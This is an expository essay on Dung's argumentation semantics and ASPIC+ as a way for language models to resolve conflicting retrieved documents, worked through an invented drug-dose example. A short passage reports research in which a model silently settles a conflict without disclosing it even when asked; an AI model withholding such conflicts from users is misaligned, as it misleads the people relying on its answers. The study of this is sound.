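# Formal argumentation semantics as a basis for how language models resolve conflicting context

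## Contradictory inputs and what a rule for them must settle

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that studies which claims a reasoner may accept when the claims conflict. Researchers treat each piece of reasoning as an argument, record which arguments attack which, and apply a fixed rule, called a semantics, to select arguments that are compatible with one another and defended against attack. Phan Minh Dung gave the theory its standard form in 1995. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now face a messier version of the same problem. People give them documents that contradict one another, or that contradict what the models learned in training, and still expect an answer. Whether argumentation semantics offers a principled way to reach that answer is an open question.

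### Where the contradictions come from

A language model learns to predict text by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights. What it learns about the world is stored in those weights, and researchers call this the model's memory, or its parametric knowledge. The weights stay fixed after training, so this knowledge can go out of date. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents for a question and gives the model both. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia through a second trained component, the retriever, which picks out the relevant passages. The combined system wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model using only its weights. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DRAGged into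 Conflicts* that the "search" modes of commercial assistants largely follow the same plan with live web pages.

A language model draws on two sources of information, its weights and the supplied text. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies contradictions by which of these each conflicting claim comes from.

In a context–memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. Xu and colleagues give two main causes: the training data is out of date, or somebody has put false information into the text. These causes call for opposite responses. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) illustrate the first with a football example. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina as men's world champions, and it should accept a prompt that reports Spain's win. But it should not accept a prompt asserting that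 the capital of Poland is London. Both prompts have the same form, a flat statement that contradicts memory, so no rule based only on form can treat both correctly.

A conflict between documents, which researchers call inter-context conflict, lies wholly within the supplied text. Many apparent conflicts of this kind are not real. Cattan and colleagues ran a search for each of 458 questions, chosen from collections likely to produce disagreement, and had trained annotators read the results. In 161 cases the sources agreed once the annotators set aside differences of wording and precision. In another 115 the answers differed but were compatible, as with the police abbreviation "CI", which stands for both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector". Of the remaining 182 cases, which were real conflicts, 115 came from contested opinions or research findings, 62 from outdated pages, and only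 5 from misinformation. Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures don't estimate how often search results conflict in general. They do suggest that someone has to establish that two documents disagree before applying any theory of disagreement.

A model's own memory can also contain conflicts, so a user who asks the same question in two phrasings can get two different answers. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, traces this to contradictory statements in the training data, and expects it for facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. Such a conflict is harder to manage than a clash with supplied text, where adding context gives some control (*Where Knowledge Collides*, 2026). Formal rules are also hard to apply to it, because they operate on statements and the weights contain no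 list of statements. Someone would first have to elicit the statements by questioning the model, and the conflict would then be between pieces of text.

### Explosion

A natural first proposal is that the model should answer with whatever follows logically from the documents. In classical logic, the kind taught in introductory courses, this proposal fails as soon as the documents contain a contradiction. Let L be "the daily limit is 40 mg", and suppose the documents contain both L and its negation. Let Q be any sentence, such as "the drug is safe for newborns".

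1. L or Q. (L is a premise, and an "or" statement holds if either half does.)
2. Not L. (This is the other premise.)
3. Therefore Q. (Line 2 rules out one half of line 1, so the other half must hold.)

The proof doesn't depend on what Q says, so the same three lines also prove that the drug is unsafe for newborns. Logicians call this explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed it. William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, and it became standard only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century.

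Explosion also follows from the classical definition of validity, so objecting to one line of the proof doesn't remove the problem. Under that definition, an inference is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. No situation makes both L and its negation true, so any inference from the two is valid, whatever its conclusion.

If the test of a language model's answer is whether it follows from the documents by classical logic, every answer passes once the documents contradict each other. The model itself does not reason this way, and reading 40 mg in one document and 20 mg in another will not make it state arbitrary facts about newborns. Removing contradictions beforehand would help, but the Stanford entry notes that no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood, so a large store may hold contradictions nobody has found. In a handful of documents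 the contradiction is easy to see, but classical logic gives no way to decide which side to give up.

### The drug-limit example

A patient asks an assistant for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The retriever returns four documents.

- Document a, a 2019 leaflet, gives the daily limit as 40 mg.
- Document b, a 2024 notice from the regulator, gives it as 20 mg.
- Document c, a trade newsletter, reports that the regulator has withdrawn the notice.
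- Document d, the regulator's register, lists the notice as in force.

One further piece of information connects them: if the regulator withdrew the notice, the limit is 40 mg.

Documents a and b disagree about the dose, and documents c and d disagree about the standing of the notice. Document c gives no dose and is relevant to the patient's question only through the connecting rule, so a system that compared only the numbers in the four texts would miss the disagreement between c and d.

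The example is invented but realistic. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked the same six patient questions about each of 1,476 medicines regulated in Australia, on matters such as dosage, side effects and use with other medicines. For evidence they collected research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025, spreading the selection over the years so that it included both older and newer findings. They checked the answers of five language models against the regulator's own leaflets and found that contradictions between closely similar abstracts made the answers worse. Using the leaflets as the answer key was sensible, but it decided in advance which source to trust, and a model given documents a to d has to work that out for itself.

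### Questions for anyone writing a rule

A rule for contradictory inputs must settle whether the system picks an answer, withholds judgement or reports the disagreement. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, base this choice on how many answers the documents support. The system should give the answer if there is exactly one, decline if the documents don't contain enough to answer, and report a conflict if they support more than one. This rule is clear but blunt, since it counts an obsolete page and its correction as two answers. Cattan and colleagues would make the response depend on why the sources differ. For outdated information they want the newer figure, with mention of the older one optional, and for contested research they want a neutral summary of the sides. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*,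 similarly divide six types of conflict into two groups. Misinformation, faulty inference and change over time leave one correct answer to find, while differences of perspective, ambiguous names and differing levels of detail call for a balanced summary.

*Who's Who* (2024), which introduces a set of test questions with conflicting sources, takes the stricter position that models should tell users about the conflict and leave the decision to them. Its disagreement with Cattan and colleagues seems to depend on how well a model can tell why two documents differ. A model that recognises an obsolete leaflet can leave it unmentioned without harming the patient, but otherwise it is guessing each time it settles a conflict for the patient, who doesn't know that it is.

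Choosing an answer is separate from disclosing the disagreement. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a small model pairs of incompatible documents and found that it could settle on one side internally without mentioning the conflict in its answer, even when the prompt asked it to describe any conflict. When given incompatible instructions, the models in *Silent Arbitration* (2026) acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses to a direct question but mentioned it unprompted in only 22% of ordinary answers. A rule that determines the dose therefore still leaves open what the model should tell the patient about documents a to d.

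A rule must also settle when the order of the inputs matters. The order of the four documents in the prompt often reflects only a retriever's relevance scores, and shuffling them does not change the safe dose. But position sometimes carries information, as when a user sends a second message to correct the first. A workable rule would have to distinguish a document's date, its place in the prompt, and the order of messages in the conversation. Models show positional biases that seem hard to justify on any of these grounds. Yang and colleagues report a bias towards earlier evidence, whereas *MillStone* (2025) cites Su and colleagues' 2024 finding that larger models favour later evidence.

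A rule must also settle how to treat repetition. Suppose three more newsletters report that the regulator withdrew the notice. They give the patient three additional witnesses if each telephoned the regulator, but none if they all copied document c. A rule that ignores duplicates discards real corroboration, and a rule that counts every copy favors whoever publishes the most. Neither works without some information about where the copies came from. Models are at risk of giving repetition too much weight, since Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source just by repeating the less credible source's claim.

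Most readers will want to rank the regulator's register above a trade newsletter, and a rule has to get that ranking from somewhere. A designer might write it in, the user might supply it, or the system might estimate it from publication dates and a source's past accuracy. Otherwise the ranking comes from what the model learned in training. Schuster and colleagues tested for such learned preferences by attributing conflicting claims to invented newspapers, agencies and individuals. They found that models on the whole favour government sources over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. That order is plausible for the drug example, but nobody chose it for that purpose, and it doesn't help when two government documents disagree. Cattan and colleagues deal with misinformation by telling the model to disregard unreliable sources. The instruction is sound, but a model can follow it only if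 it already has a way to identify them.

### Rules, descriptions and outside procedures

A rule for how a model should answer is a standard that applies even if no model meets it. Cattan and colleagues' list of desired responses is one example. Schuster and colleagues' ranking of sources describes which sources models prefer, and it would be just as accurate if that preference were unwise.

Software can also do part of the model's job. Huq and colleagues built a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, to label the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. A system can use the label to decide when to report a conflict, but the classifier cannot resolve one.

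Argumentation semantics could serve in any of these roles, but success in one is weak evidence that it would succeed in another. It can be a valid standard even if models don't follow it. Claiming that models already reason this way would require evidence from their behaviour. A separate program could compute exactly which arguments to accept, but the translation of four documents into arguments and attacks could still be wrong.

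### Four views

Argumentation theorists who follow Dung think a reasoner should accept claims that can be defended against every attack on them. In belief revision, the tradition of the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, a reasoner should take in new information consistently while giving up as little as possible of what it already believes. Belief merging, an offshoot, combines several sources without treating any of them as the latest. Paraconsistent logicians, among them Newton da Costa, Nuel Belnap and Graham Priest, reject explosion and reason with the contradiction still in place, because they think an inconsistent theory need not be absurd, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. The remaining view, that the trained model should do the weighing itself, is more a working practice than a school. Developers adopt it whenever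 they put retrieved documents into a prompt and let the model write the answer. They sometimes also instruct the model to reason about the conflict first, which Cattan and colleagues found to help.

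## Argumentation semantics: accepting sets of arguments that defend themselves

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) begins with a dispute between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for the lack of negotiations, because it doesn't recognise the first speaker's government. The second replies that the refusal is mutual, so neither can press the accusation without also accusing their own side. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins. Dung finds the principle in an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and sets out to formalise it mathematically.

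Documents a, b and c from the drug-limit example are related in the same way. The leaflet (a, 40 mg) and the notice (b, 20 mg) contradict each other. The newsletter (c) would settle the conflict in favour of the leaflet, but the register (d) contradicts the newsletter.

### The definitions

Dung ignores the content of arguments and keeps only the attacks between them. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs. The pair (x, y) belongs to R when x attacks y. For the four documents:

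A = {a, b, c, d}
R = {(a, b), (b, a), (c, b), (d, c)}

Someone has to choose these attacks before the theory can be applied, and making the attack from d to c one-way already favours the register over the newsletter. A set S of arguments attacks x if any member of S attacks x.

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks itself or another member.
- S defends x if S attacks every attacker of x. An argument without attackers needs no help, so even the empty set defends it.
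- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- S is the grounded extension if it is the smallest complete extension.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it. The name has nothing to do with preferring one source to another.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.

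The set {a, c} shows why Dung requires more than freedom from conflict. The leaflet and the newsletter are consistent, and together they imply that the regulator withdrew the notice and the limit is therefore 40 mg. But d attacks c, and neither a nor c attacks d, so the set is not admissible, even though it is conflict-free. A system that only looked for documents that fit together could give the patient this explanation and leave the register's entry unanswered. The set {a} is admissible, since a attacks its only attacker, b. The theory therefore allows the 40 mg limit but rules out the newsletter as a reason for it.

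### Solving the drug-limit example

Dung computes the grounded extension with the characteristic function F, which maps any set S of arguments to the set of all arguments that S defends. The computation starts with the empty set and applies F until the result stops changing. The empty set defends only d, the one argument without an attacker, so F(∅) = {d}. The set {d} defends d but not b, because a and c both attack b and d attacks only c. It doesn't defend a either, because b attacks a and d does not attack b. Hence F({d}) = {d}, and the grounded extension is {d}.

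*An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) describes the same computation as a labelling procedure, which is easier to follow by hand. The procedure labels each argument IN (accepted), OUT (rejected) or UNDEC (undecided).

1. Label IN every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers are all OUT.
2. Label OUT every argument that has an attacker labelled IN.
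3. Repeat these steps until neither adds a label.
4. Label whatever remains UNDEC.

For the four documents, the procedure labels d IN and then c OUT. It stops there because the notice and the leaflet attack each other and neither is OUT, so both are UNDEC. The system may state that the notice is in force, but it may not state a dose.

This result looks overcautious, since most people would say that a notice in force from 2024 beats a leaflet from 2019, but the graph does not record that the notice is newer or that it comes from the regulator. If a designer records this by ranking b above a, the attack from a on b fails. Then d is IN, c is OUT, b is IN because its only remaining attacker is OUT, and a is OUT. The grounded extension is {b, d}, and the answer is 20 mg. The newsletter defeated the notice, but the register defeated the newsletter, which made the notice acceptable again. This is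 called reinstatement, and some logicians dispute it.

The result is just as sensitive to the other attacks. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that reuses Dung's title 25 years later, contains a debate about two drug therapies with the same graph plus one attack. The arguments of experts who doubt a clinical trial and those of experts who trust it attack each other, which is like letting the newsletter also attack the register. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

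| Graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c only | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| All four documents | {d} | {a, d} and {b, d} |
| All four, and c also attacks d | empty | {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, d} |
| All four, with b ranked above a | {b, d} | {b, d} |

Every preferred extension in the table is also stable.

### What to tell the patient when there are several extensions

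The original four documents have two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. An argument is sceptically accepted if every extension contains it and credulously accepted if at least one does. So d is accepted in both senses, a and b are only credulously accepted, and c is accepted in neither sense. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) distinguishes three policies for drawing conclusions from several extensions, and these correspond closely to the choices an assistant faces.

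The assistant could pick one extension and answer from it. The patient would get one answer, 40 mg or 20 mg, and the assistant could rebut every listed objection to it. Horty finds this policy sensible and common in everyday life, but points out that two reasoners may pick differently. This is a serious fault for a drug dose, because two patients with the same question could get different limits.

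Endorsing every claim that at least one extension supports means reporting several answers. Horty objects that the resulting list contains both a claim and its negation. Each entry can be softened to "there is good reason to believe this", but then readers can't tell from the list what to conclude. This objection matters less for an assistant, which can let the user decide. Reporting the extensions is also better than just listing the documents. Each extension is a consistent position, and c belongs to neither, so the assistant would tell the patient about both doses but not about the supposed withdrawal.

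The sceptical policy is to conclude only what every extension supports. Here the assistant does not give a dose, but it can still say that the notice is in force. Horty thinks this is the most promising of the three policies for defining what follows from conflicting information, but he raises a difficulty for it, the yacht case described below.

Dung's definitions determine which positions are available, but a designer still has to choose which of these policies an assistant should follow when there are two. Acceptance is also weaker than belief. The 25-year retrospective gives the example of a person who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it. An accepted argument is one the reasoner has to grant given the arguments presented, all of which could come from bad documents.

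### Why think these are the right definitions?

Dung admits that nobody can prove the theory correct and supports it with two kinds of example. The first is older systems for reasoning with exceptions, which are special cases of the theory. Raymond Reiter's default logic, a theory of conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them, corresponds to stable extensions. John Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning corresponds to the grounded extension, at least when each argument has finitely many attackers. Logic programs are also special cases under several standard readings.

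The other kind comes from economics and matching. In cooperative game theory, players form coalitions and divide the winnings, and one division dominates another if some coalition can do better by switching to it. If we treat each division as an argument and domination as attack, the stable extensions are exactly the "solutions" that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had defined fifty years earlier. The stable marriage problem is to pair people off so that no two would rather have each other than their partners, and the valid pairings are again the stable extensions.

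The games seem to be the better evidence. Reiter and Pollock were trying to formalise much the same intuitions as Dung, so their agreement with him is not very surprising, while von Neumann and Morgenstern were working on a different problem. Still, neither kind of example shows whether a system that follows the definitions will give true answers about drug limits. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, call Dung's theory a calculus of conflict and warn against treating it as sufficient on its own. Someone must first build the arguments and attacks, and afterwards draw conclusions from the accepted arguments.

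### What the theory guarantees

Each graph has exactly one grounded extension. If S defends x, then any set containing S also defends x. So applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, can only add arguments, and with finitely many arguments it must stop at some set G with F(G) = G. Every complete extension E satisfies F(E) = E and contains the empty set, so it contains F(∅), then F(F(∅)), and eventually all of G.

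We still need to show that G is conflict-free. Suppose S is conflict-free and defends both x and y, and x attacks y. S defends y, so some member s of S attacks x. S also defends x, so some member of S attacks s. Then two members of S conflict, which contradicts the assumption that S is conflict-free. So no step of the construction can introduce a conflict.

The order of the documents doesn't affect the computation, because A and R are sets, which have no order. Baroni and colleagues state the broader principle that two frameworks with the same pattern of attacks get the same result, whatever their arguments are about. They know of no published semantics that violates it. One of their worked examples, a chain of four nameless arguments, has the same shape as the drug-limit graph and the same solution. The guarantee covers only the computation, so if a language model identifies different attacks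 after the documents are shuffled, the answer can change.

In this theory, repeating a claim does not strengthen it. If three more newsletters repeat the withdrawal story and the register contradicts each of them, all four have the same attacker, d, so all four are OUT and the extensions are otherwise unchanged. The same is true of independent reports, because a set either answers an attack or does not, however many reports agree.

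Anyone can check the result line by line by confirming that every argument labelled IN has only attackers labelled OUT, and that every argument labelled OUT has at least one attacker labelled IN. If the patient asks why the assistant disregarded the newsletter, the assistant can answer that the register contradicts the newsletter and nothing contradicts the register. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had an algorithm write such explanations for 62,000 randomly generated frameworks, to train and test language models.

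The most important property for avoiding explosion is that a conflict does not affect unrelated arguments. In Dung's theory, an argument about newborns with no attacks to or from the four documents keeps the status it would have had without them. Baroni and colleagues call this property non-interference. Grounded, preferred and complete semantics all have it, but stable semantics does not. For example, a web page that carries the notice "nothing on this page is reliable" could be modelled as an argument that attacks itself. If no other argument attacks it, no stable extension exists, because a conflict-free set can neither include the page nor attack it. That one page would leave the system without a position on the dose, the newborns or anything else. This alone seems a sufficient reason not to use stable semantics on documents from the open web.

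### Cycles

Dung proved that a finite framework without cycles of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so the choice between these semantics doesn't matter. This is because a finite graph without cycles always has an argument with no attackers. The labelling procedure labels that argument IN and its targets OUT, then sets them all aside. The remaining graph has no cycles either, so the procedure can repeat until every argument is IN or OUT.

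In the drug-limit example the only cycle is the mutual attack between a and b, and ranking b above a removed it. More generally, if a strict ranking covers all the sources and attacks succeed only from a higher source on a lower one, no cycle can form, because each attack in a chain leads to a lower-ranked source. So a complete ranking guarantees a single answer. The ranking settles much of the example, but the semantics is still needed to get from "the register beats the newsletter" to "the notice stands", because the register, the highest-ranked document, gives no dose.

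Without such a ranking, cycles are normal, because two documents that contradict each other will usually attack each other. Cycles of odd length cause the most trouble. Suppose three review sites each publish an article discrediting the next: p attacks q, q attacks r, and r attacks p. Any two of them conflict, and none is admissible alone, since {p} attacks q but does not defend itself against r, and likewise for the others. The only admissible set is the empty one, which is therefore both the grounded extension and the only preferred extension, and there is no stable extension. If a fourth site joins the ring, so that r attacks s and s attacks p, then {p, r} and {q, s} are both preferred and both stable. It is hard to see why adding one site should create two acceptable positions where there were none. Baroni and colleagues report that Pollock regarded this unequal treatment of odd and even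 cycles as a defect.

Dung replies that the absence of a stable extension is not necessarily a "bug". His example is a version of the marriage problem in which anyone may marry anyone. Two people love each other, and three others form a love triangle in which each wants the next. No stable arrangement exists for the three, so the framework has no stable extension. Its only preferred extension contains just the happy couple. Dung says that any fault lies in the situation, not the framework, and that a faithful model should not invent a solution.

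This is convincing up to a point. When three sites discredit one another and there is no other evidence, it is reasonable to trust none of them, and the couple's case shows that preferred semantics limits how far the problem spreads. But this doesn't explain why the ring of four should come out differently. A defender can point out that under grounded semantics every site in both rings is UNDEC, so the discrepancy affects only those who want the bolder answers that preferred extensions provide.

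Other theorists have tried to treat all cycles alike by dropping the demand for admissibility. Two such proposals, stage semantics and CF2 semantics, allow {p}, {q} and {r} as separate extensions of the ring of three. Baroni and colleagues point out that stage semantics can reject an unattacked argument, and that both proposals can lead to contradictory conclusions once the arguments have logical content. For example, suppose John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem bicycle. Each person's wish is a reason to expect them to ride, but the bicycle has only two seats, so from any two of them riding, one can argue that the third is not.

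The arguments that John, Mary and Suzy will each ride the tandem, together with the fact that it has two seats, form a conflict-free set. No member attacks another, because each attack comes from an argument that combines two of the riders with the seat limit. Yet the set puts three people on two seats. It is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks the argument that John must stay behind if the other two ride. Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proved in 2007 that admissible sets of properly constructed arguments always have consistent conclusions. Stage and CF2 semantics handle the basic tandem case correctly, but both fail on slightly more elaborate versions. For an assistant that states doses, consistency seems more important than treating rings of three and rings of four arguments alike.

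### Floating conclusions

Suppose the patient instead asks whether 60 mg a day is over the limit. The limit is 40 mg according to {a, d} and 20 mg according to {b, d}, so both extensions support the answer yes, but for different reasons. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called this a floating conclusion. Grounded semantics, the most cautious of the semantics, accepts only {d}, which contains neither reason, so a system that relies on it can't warn the patient about 60 mg.

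Horty argues that accepting the conclusions shared by all preferred extensions, though an obvious remedy, can go badly wrong. He imagines a narrator whose dying parents have half a million dollars each. The narrator's brother writes that he will inherit their father's money and the narrator will inherit their mother's. Their sister writes that she will inherit their mother's money and the narrator will inherit their father's. Both siblings have always been reliable. Both letters imply that the narrator will inherit half a million, and on that basis the narrator could put a large deposit on a yacht and lose it if the money doesn't come. But the letters contradict each other and could both be wrong, so the shared conclusion looks much less safe than their agreement suggests.

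Prakken (2002), in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning*, replied that some of Horty's counterexamples depend on hidden assumptions. In the yacht case, the assumption is that witnesses who contradict each other lose credibility. Adding this assumption to the graph creates attacks on both letters, and no floating conclusion remains. This preserves the theory, but whoever builds the graph has to notice an assumption that appears in neither letter.

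In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) sorted ten cases by whether people find the conclusion acceptable. After asking people informally, without running a study, they judged four acceptable and six not. They propose accepting a floating conclusion unless there is a particular reason to reject it, and they name two such reasons. The first is that there may be a compromise between the conflicting claims from which the conclusion doesn't follow. If one witness calls a cup red and another calls it yellow, both imply that it has a primary colour, but it may well be orange. The second is that the conflict may discredit the sources altogether, as when one witness to a murder reports seeing a knife and another reports seeing a gun.

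The 60 mg warning passes both tests. A dose of 60 mg would still exceed a compromise limit of 30 mg. The conflict between the leaflet and the notice doesn't make either publisher look unreliable, because limits change and the two documents are five years apart. If the two figures came from anonymous forum posts, the second test would be much harder to pass. Applying the tests requires knowledge about doses and publishers that the attack graph doesn't contain.

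### The cost of computing an answer

To reach floating conclusions, an assistant has to find preferred extensions, which in the worst case takes much more computation than finding the grounded one. The labelling procedure for the grounded extension adds at least one label in every productive round, so with n arguments it needs at most n such rounds. Each round only has to go through the list of attacks, so a computer can run the procedure on very large graphs.

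Twenty unrelated pairs of documents, each pair in mutual conflict, have 2²⁰ preferred extensions, or just over a million. A system doesn't always need to list them all. To show that some preferred extension contains x, it only needs to find one admissible set containing x, because Dung proved that every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. Checking a proposed set is easy, but finding one is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Sceptical acceptance is harder still, because refuting it requires a preferred extension without x, and even checking that no larger admissible set contains a given one can be difficult.

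Computation time doesn't matter for four documents, since there are only sixteen sets to check. Typical graphs may also be much easier to handle than the worst case. The random frameworks that Li and colleagues generated had between 6 and 25 arguments and averaged only 1.4 preferred extensions each, though graphs built from real documents may differ from random ones. Computation time becomes a practical concern for a system that stores thousands of conflicting claims together and has to determine which of them are accepted in every preferred extension.

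## Where attacks, preferences and strengths come from

Dung's definitions start from a finished graph, which someone drew by hand in the drug-limit example. A system that receives four documents has to derive the attacks from their content. ASPIC+, which grew out of a 2004–2007 European research project, sets out how to do this. Modgil and Prakken stress in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* that it is a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself. It fixes how premises, rules, attacks and preferences fit together, and the user supplies all of them.

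### Building the arguments

Premises in ASPIC+ are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which are uncertain. Rules also come in two kinds. A strict rule (→) guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold, while a defeasible rule (⇒) only creates a presumption in favour of it. An argument starts from premises and applies rules one after another, and each stage along the way is a sub-argument. The four documents give these arguments:

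- a: the leaflet states 40 mg ⇒ the limit is 40 mg
- b: the notice states 20 mg ⇒ the limit is 20 mg
- c: the newsletter reports a withdrawal ⇒ the regulator withdrew the notice
- d: the register lists the notice as in force ⇒ the regulator did not withdraw it

All four rules are defeasible because documents can be wrong. Modgil and Prakken show how to take such rules from the philosopher Douglas Walton's argument schemes, which are stock patterns of everyday reasoning, each with critical questions. Under one scheme, if a source is in a position to know whether a claim is true and asserts it, the claim is presumably true. The critical questions are whether the source is in that position, did assert the claim, and is trustworthy.

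On their own, a and b don't conflict, because "the limit is 40 mg" is not the negation of "the limit is 20 mg". To make them conflict, someone has to add strict rules that allow a drug only one daily limit. Those rules would be wrong if the leaflet's figure were for adults and the notice's were for children. Cattan and colleagues' annotators found many apparent conflicts of this sort.

The amount of material grows quickly. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) formalizes one American lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball using 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, which produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks.

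### Three kinds of attack

An undermining attack targets an ordinary premise. If the newsletter never mentioned a withdrawal and the retriever picked up a headline from a neighbouring page, that fact undermines c.

An argument rebuts another when it supports the opposite of a conclusion that the other reached by a defeasible rule. Arguments c and d rebut each other because one concludes that the regulator withdrew the notice and the other concludes that it did not.

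An undercutting attack targets the step from premises to conclusion. *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) uses an example from Pollock in which an object looks red, so presumably it is red. If we then learn that a red light is shining on it, we lose our reason for thinking it is red, but we gain no reason for thinking it is some other colour.

Nobody can attack a strict step or a conclusion reached by one. A strict rule's conclusion is true whenever its conditions are true, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to attack something earlier in the argument.

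### Which attacks succeed

ASPIC+ calls a successful attack a defeat and applies Dung's semantics to the defeats. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless its target is strictly preferred to the attacker. The target here is the sub-argument under attack, not the whole argument that contains it. An undercutting attack succeeds regardless of preferences.

This explains why the attack in the original graph goes only one way. The register and the newsletter rebut each other, but the register is ranked higher, so only its attack remains.

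The type of an attack can also change the dose, even when the documents and their ranking stay the same. Suppose the register is removed and the notice (b) ranks above both the leaflet (a) and the newsletter (c). If the designer takes the newsletter's argument to be "the notice was withdrawn, so the limit is 40 mg", the attack rebuts b. It fails because b ranks higher, and the answer is 20 mg. If the designer instead takes the argument to be that a withdrawn notice is no evidence for any limit, the attack undercuts b. It succeeds despite the newsletter's low rank, the leaflet's claim is reinstated, and the answer is 40 mg.

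The undercut seems to describe more accurately what withdrawing a notice does, but it allows the least reliable source to cancel the most reliable one whenever no other argument attacks the undercut. A cautious designer could require evidence that the newsletter was in a position to know before counting its report.

Designers also have to decide what to do with an attack that fails. The usual approach, described in Amgoud and Vesic's *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks* (2011), is to ignore it and apply the semantics to the remaining attacks. In the hand-drawn graph without the register, c attacks b but b does not attack c. If b ranks highest, ignoring the attack from c leaves both unattacked. The system then accepts both that the limit is 20 mg and that the regulator withdrew the notice, although the withdrawal would make the limit 40 mg. Čyras and Toni's *ABA+*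 reverses such attacks instead, so b attacks c and only b is accepted.

ASPIC+ also reaches the second result if the strict rules are complete. A limit of 20 mg implies that the limit is not 40 mg, and hence that the regulator did not withdraw the notice, so b yields a rebuttal of c. The hand-drawn graph left this attack out. The omission illustrates Prakken's point in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation* that a general model of preferences must specify the structure of arguments and the nature of attack.

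### Last link or weakest link

An argument may combine strong and weak parts, so ranking rules or sources does not by itself rank arguments. ASPIC+ has two standard ways to compare arguments. The last-link ordering uses only the last defeasible rule in each argument, while the weakest-link ordering uses every uncertain premise and every defeasible rule.

Modgil and Prakken illustrate the difference with a professor who snores in a university library.

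- Snoring ⇒ misbehaviour (weak rule), and misbehaviour ⇒ no access (strong rule)
- Being a professor ⇒ access (medium rule)

The premise that the person snores is also less certain than the premise that they are a professor. Under the last-link principle, the strong rule against misbehaviour beats the medium rule for professors, so the library denies the professor access. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for denying access is only as strong as the doubtful step from snoring to misbehaviour, so the library admits the professor.

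They then give an example with the same structure but a different subject. Somebody born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, and Scottish people presumably like whisky, but this person is a fitness enthusiast, and fitness enthusiasts presumably don't. Here doubt about an early step should, it seems, weaken the final conclusion, as it does under weakest-link. Modgil and Prakken report the view that last-link suits legal and other normative rules, and suggest that weakest-link may suit reasoning about facts. Weakest-link would then be the natural choice for conflicting documents, though language models handle it worse than last-link in Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues' *ArgGYM* (2026).

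Even "weakest" needs a definition when an argument contains several rules. The library result depends on the elitist comparison, in which a set of rules is weaker if one of its members is weaker than everything in the other set. The democratic comparison counts a set as weaker only if each of its members is weaker than something in the other set. The strong rule against misbehaviour is not weaker than the professors' rule, so under the democratic comparison neither argument is weaker. Each then defeats the other, and grounded semantics leaves the professor's access undecided.

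### When accepted conclusions contradict each other

A system can follow Dung's definitions exactly and still accept a contradiction if it uses the wrong attacks. Caminada and Amgoud show this with the example of John, who wears something like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends.

- Ring ⇒ married, and married → has a wife
- Out late ⇒ bachelor, and bachelor → has no wife

The argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor. The grounded extension contains both, so the system concludes that John is both married and a bachelor.

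Caminada and Amgoud propose three rationality postulates to exclude such results. The postulates apply to the conclusions of each extension and to the conclusions that all extensions share.

- Closure: whenever the accepted conclusions satisfy the conditions of a strict rule, the system accepts the rule's conclusion too.
- Direct consistency: no accepted conclusion is the negation of another.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears when one adds everything the strict rules derive from the accepted conclusions.

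John's case satisfies direct consistency, because "bachelor" is not literally the negation of "married". It violates closure, since the system accepts that he is married but not that he has a wife. It also violates indirect consistency, because a user who drew the missing conclusions would infer both that he has a wife and that he does not. Closure and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency, because a closed set already contains everything the strict rules can derive from it.

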